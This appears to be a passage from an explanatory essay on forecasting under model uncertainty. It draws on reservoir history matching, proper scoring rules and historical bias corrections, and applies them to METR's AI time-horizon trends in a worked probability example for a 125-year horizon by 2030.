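1. Calibrate the reservoir model as usual and record the lowest misfit found.
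2. Starting from that match, change the permeabilities to make the forecast value of future production as high as possible, without letting the misfit rise by more than a small threshold. Then repeat the search for the lowest value.

During the second step, the computer checks the misfit after each change. While the misfit is within the threshold, the computer moves the permeabilities in a direction that alters the forecast but barely affects the fit. When the misfit exceeds the threshold, the computer improves the fit again before continuing.

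They tried this on two invented fields, keeping the plan for operating the wells fixed.

| | Egg model | Brugge model |
|---|---|---|
| Active grid blocks | 18,553 | 60,048 |
| History | 1.5 years | 10 years |
| Forecast | 4.5 years | 20 years |
| Errors in the measurements | None | 10% |
| Highest forecast value ÷ lowest | 4.4 | 1.195 |

In the Egg model, the two extremes were 63% above and below their average, even though both matched 288 error-free measurements very closely. That gap would matter to a company considering an investment in the field. In the Brugge model the gap was much smaller, and it shrank further when the researchers added seismic surveys and prior information about the rock. Using production and seismic data together, they also tried misfit thresholds from 1.5% of the minimum down to 0.15%. Tighter thresholds narrowed the gap only slightly, and the tightest still left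 a gap of about 17%.

The Brugge results took 200 pairs of simulations at about 13 minutes a pair, or nearly two days of computing. The method also needs a way to calculate how the misfit and the forecast respond to each parameter. The search can get stuck before it reaches the true extremes, so the real bounds may be wider. The bounds also have no probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether the highest forecast is fairly likely or almost impossible.

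The same search takes seconds for a growth curve. Suppose five readings lie exactly on a curve that starts at 1 and doubles every period, each with a typical error of 10%. An analyst who knows the initial growth rate but not the ceiling can lower the ceiling to 150 before the misfit rises by 4, which is roughly the 95% limit for one unknown. The forecasts for period 15 that still fit therefore run from about 149 to 32,768. The upper bound would be higher if the analyst also considered curves whose growth rate increases over time.

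### Later data and a score for the whole forecast

To test a forecasting method, an analyst can hide the latest data, calibrate on the rest, and forecast the hidden data. For a time series, the common shortcut of hiding one observation at a time mostly tests how well a model fills gaps between known points, rather than how well it forecasts, as *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) explains.

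*Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models* (Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari, 2019) compares two ways to test a model, predicting single hidden observations from all the others and forecasting each observation from earlier ones alone. In simulations, the first test overstated how well models would predict the next value whenever the series had a trend. For 98 years of water levels in Lake Huron, the first test gave a log score of −88.9 and the second gave −93.5 (higher is better). The second test normally requires a new calibration for every forecast, but the paper's approximation needed only three for the lake's 78 forecasts.

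This also limits stacking. When the weights are learned by hiding one result at a time and predicting it from the others, curves that fill gaps well get more weight. The same formula also works with predictions of later results from earlier ones.

The analyst also needs a score that covers the whole forecast and not only its central value. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) reviews scores that are "strictly proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they believe. For a quantity such as a date, one of these is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

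CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be no higher than x, and y is the actual outcome. The term 1[x ≥ y] is 0 when x is below the outcome and 1 otherwise, which is what a perfect forecast would have been. The score adds up the squared gap between F(x) and this term over all values of x. A perfect forecast scores zero. The score has the same units as the outcome, so a forecast of a single date that is wrong by one year scores 1 year.

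Suppose three forecasters all give a normal distribution centred on the start of 2030:

| Standard deviation | Score if it happens at the start of 2030 | Score if it happens a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| 1 year | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 3 years | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The narrow forecast scores best if it is right but worst if it is a year off. The very wide forecast scores poorly in both cases, so forecasters can't protect their scores by making every range that wide.

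Reservoir engineers have used withheld data to choose between descriptions of model error. In *Model selection for error generalization in history matching*, Nezhad Karim Nobakht, Christie and Demyanov (2018) fitted several descriptions to one part of the data and compared them on another, and some failed badly in prediction. For AI time horizons, Nguyen and Fithian used proper scores to evaluate predictions on withheld families of tasks. This tests how well each system's horizon is measured, but not the trend from one system to the next.

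Testing the trend is harder because the record is short. Moss's main data set covers less than three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Hiding the last year would leave less than two years for calibration and would test forecasts only one year ahead. Passing that test would be weak support for a forecast five years ahead. The alternative is to record forecasts now and score them later. Cotra's January forecast, with a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026, will be ready to score within weeks.

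### Correcting a range with past errors

Nesvold and Bratvold tested three corrections on dozens of completed forecasts from Norwegian oil fields. The first replaces the company's forecast with the reference class forecast built from abandoned fields. The second keeps only the company's expected value and multiplies it by three factors to get a new P10, mean and P90. The third multiplies the company's own P10, mean and P90 each by a separate factor.

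They chose the factor for the mean so that past production would have matched the corrected forecast on average. They chose the other two so that about a tenth of past outcomes would have fallen below the corrected P10 and a tenth above the corrected P90. With their factors for the first four years, a forecast in millions of barrels would change like this:

| | P10 | Mean | P90 |
|---|---|---|---|
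| Company's forecast | 6.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Multiples of the company's mean | 3.1 | 7.9 | 11.3 |
| Company's three numbers, each corrected | 2.5 | 7.9 | 12.9 |

Nesvold and Bratvold tested both corrections on fields they had not used to set the factors. Both removed the average optimism and made the ranges contain about the right share of outcomes. They also computed a skill score from a version of the CRPS adjusted for field size. The score is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one as good as the reference class forecast. The companies' original forecasts scored below 0 in every year, and both corrections scored only slightly above it. Correcting all three of a company's numbers worked no better than using its mean alone, so its P10 and P90 added little or no useful information.

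The corrections assume that future errors will resemble past ones. When Nesvold and Bratvold fitted the correction factors to fields that started by 2013 and tested them on later fields, the ranges were still much better than the companies', but production again fell short of the corrected mean. The factors for the ends of the range are also uncertain because they depend on a few extreme fields. For example, the factor that turns the mean into a P10 rises from 0.28 for the first five years to 0.54 for the first six.

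AI forecasters have few completed forecasts, and those were wrong in both directions. Cotra's January forecast looked too low by March, while progress on the measurable predictions in *AI 2027* ran at about 65% of the expected pace. These errors are a reason to widen ranges, but not to shift them all earlier or later.

### An observation that would separate the models

The models that remain after calibration usually disagree about something that can be measured before the main forecast can be checked. A forecaster should name that measurement, say when it will be available, and state in advance how each result would change the weight given to each model. If the models' predictions differ by less than the measurement error, the result will do little to distinguish them.

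METR's tasks could not meet that condition in early 2026. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks a system can solve and others it can't, but Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. David Rein of METR warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The 95% interval for that system's time horizon, 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, or nearly 16 months of progress at Moss's doubling time. Moss's linear and quadratic curves reach a one-month horizon only ten months apart, so one such measurement would not be enough to distinguish them.

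The longer tasks in METR's November update should help, although most of the times given for humans to complete them are estimates. The forecaster also has to define the event. METR notes that its tasks are self-contained, while most months-long human work requires collaboration, and that reasonable people could extend the set of tasks in ways that give quite different trends. "One month" could also mean either about 167 hours of work or 720 hours of calendar time. At the November pace, with a time horizon that starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, AI systems would reach 167 hours in mid-2027 and 720 hours in about February 2028.

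### A forecast for the 125-year horizon

Moss's published dates are enough for a worked example. He fitted the curves to systems released up to December 2025, so a current forecast would need new fits, but the arithmetic would be the same.

If the forecast date follows a normal distribution, a 95% range can be converted into the probability of reaching a horizon by a given date. The range is 3.92 standard deviations wide, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. The quadratic curve's 95% range for a 125-year horizon runs from July 2028 to March 2032, which is 44 months, so the standard deviation is 11.2 months. The end of 2030 is 12.5 months, or 1.11 standard deviations, after the curve's mean date of December 2029, which gives an 87% probability of reaching the horizon by then.

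| Curve | Mean date | Standard deviation | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | July 2032 | 7.1 months | 0.5% |
| Power law | June 2030 | 12.5 months | 70% |
| Quadratic | December 2029 | 11.2 months | 87% |
| Saturating | Almost never | – | About 0% |

With equal weights, the mixture gives (0.5 + 70 + 87 + 0)/4, or about 39%. But the quadratic and the power law both describe accelerating growth, so equal weights count it twice. A second weighting gives one third each to steady growth, accelerating growth and levelling off. Another weighting drops the saturating curve, because METR's later results are evidence against a ceiling near the early-2026 level.

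| Weighting | Linear | Power law | Quadratic | Saturating | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 39% |
| Equal by type of growth | 33% | 17% | 17% | 33% | 26% |
| No levelling off | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 52% |

The normal approximation also affects the equal-weight figure. Moss's ranges extend further after the mean than before it, and centring each distribution on the middle of its range would lower the figure from 39% to 31%. Making every distribution 50% wider, to allow for uncertain human times, would lower the figure only to 36%.

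The one-month horizon can serve as the earlier test. By the same approximation, the chance of reaching it before March 2028 is 3% on the linear curve, 62% on the power law and 77% on the quadratic. If AI systems reach it by then, Bayes' rule moves nearly all the weight to the two accelerating curves, and the chance of a 125-year horizon by the end of 2030 rises to about 77%. If they don't, that chance falls to about 18%. This calculation updates only the weights. Refitting the curves as well would probably move the forecast further, since a curve that reaches the one-month horizon early will tend to reach the 125-year horizon early too. The test would not distinguish the quadratic from the power law, because they give similar chances of passing it.

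The forecaster could then publish this statement:

> There is about a 39% chance that an AI system will have a 50% time horizon of at least 125 years by the end of 2030. This estimate gives equal weight to four growth curves fitted to METR's results up to December 2025. On their own, the curves give less than 1% (linear), 70% (power law), 87% (quadratic) and about 0% (saturating). Two other weightings give 26% and 52%. The P10 date is spring 2029 and the P50 date is autumn 2031. There is no P90 date, because the saturating curve has a quarter of the weight and almost never reaches 125 years. If an AI system reaches a one-month horizon before March 2028, the 39% will rise to about 77%, and otherwise it will fall to about 18%. These figures do not allow for errors in the human task times or for other growth curves.

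### Wide ranges, chosen weights and missing models

Whether a forecast of 26% to 52% is precise enough to use depends on the decision. Suppose a government is considering a safeguard that will prevent a loss only if the 125-year horizon arrives by the end of 2030. On average, the safeguard is worth buying if its cost is less than the probability times the loss. It is therefore worth buying under all three weightings if it costs 10% of the loss, and under none of them if it costs 70%. The choice of weights affects the decision only if the safeguard costs between 26% and 52% of the loss, and in that range the government has a reason to wait for better evidence if it can.

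A falsely narrow range is expensive too. Nesvold and Bratvold point out that oil companies don't pay for pipes and processing capacity they don't expect to need. If a field could produce more than its P90, the equipment may not be able to handle the extra oil.

The weights are partly a matter of judgment, but so is publishing only the linear curve, which implicitly gives it a weight of 100%. If the forecaster lists each curve's result, readers who disagree with the weights can calculate their own answer. For example, giving the linear curve a weight of 70% and each of the other three 10% produces an answer of about 16%.

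The most serious objection is that a mixture covers only the models someone wrote down. Moss's main comparison left out a trend with a bend, which got most of the weight when Korenblit tried it. Stacking doesn't solve this. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (Yoo, 2018) repeats a point that Yao and colleagues had conceded, that a weighted mixture can't reproduce the true distribution if that distribution isn't a mixture of the candidates. In their example, the true mean is 3.4. Putting 60% of the weight on the candidate with mean 3 and 40% on the one with mean 4 gives the right mean, but the resulting distribution is too wide.

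A forecaster can at least reserve some weight for the possibility that none of the models is right. If that weight is 20%, the four curves contribute 0.8 × 39%, or 31%. The missing model could add between 0 and 20 points, so the forecast becomes 31% to 51%. A long record of how often outcomes fell outside every candidate's range would show how much weight to reserve. AI forecasters don't yet have such a record, so the 20% is a guess, and the forecaster should label it as one.
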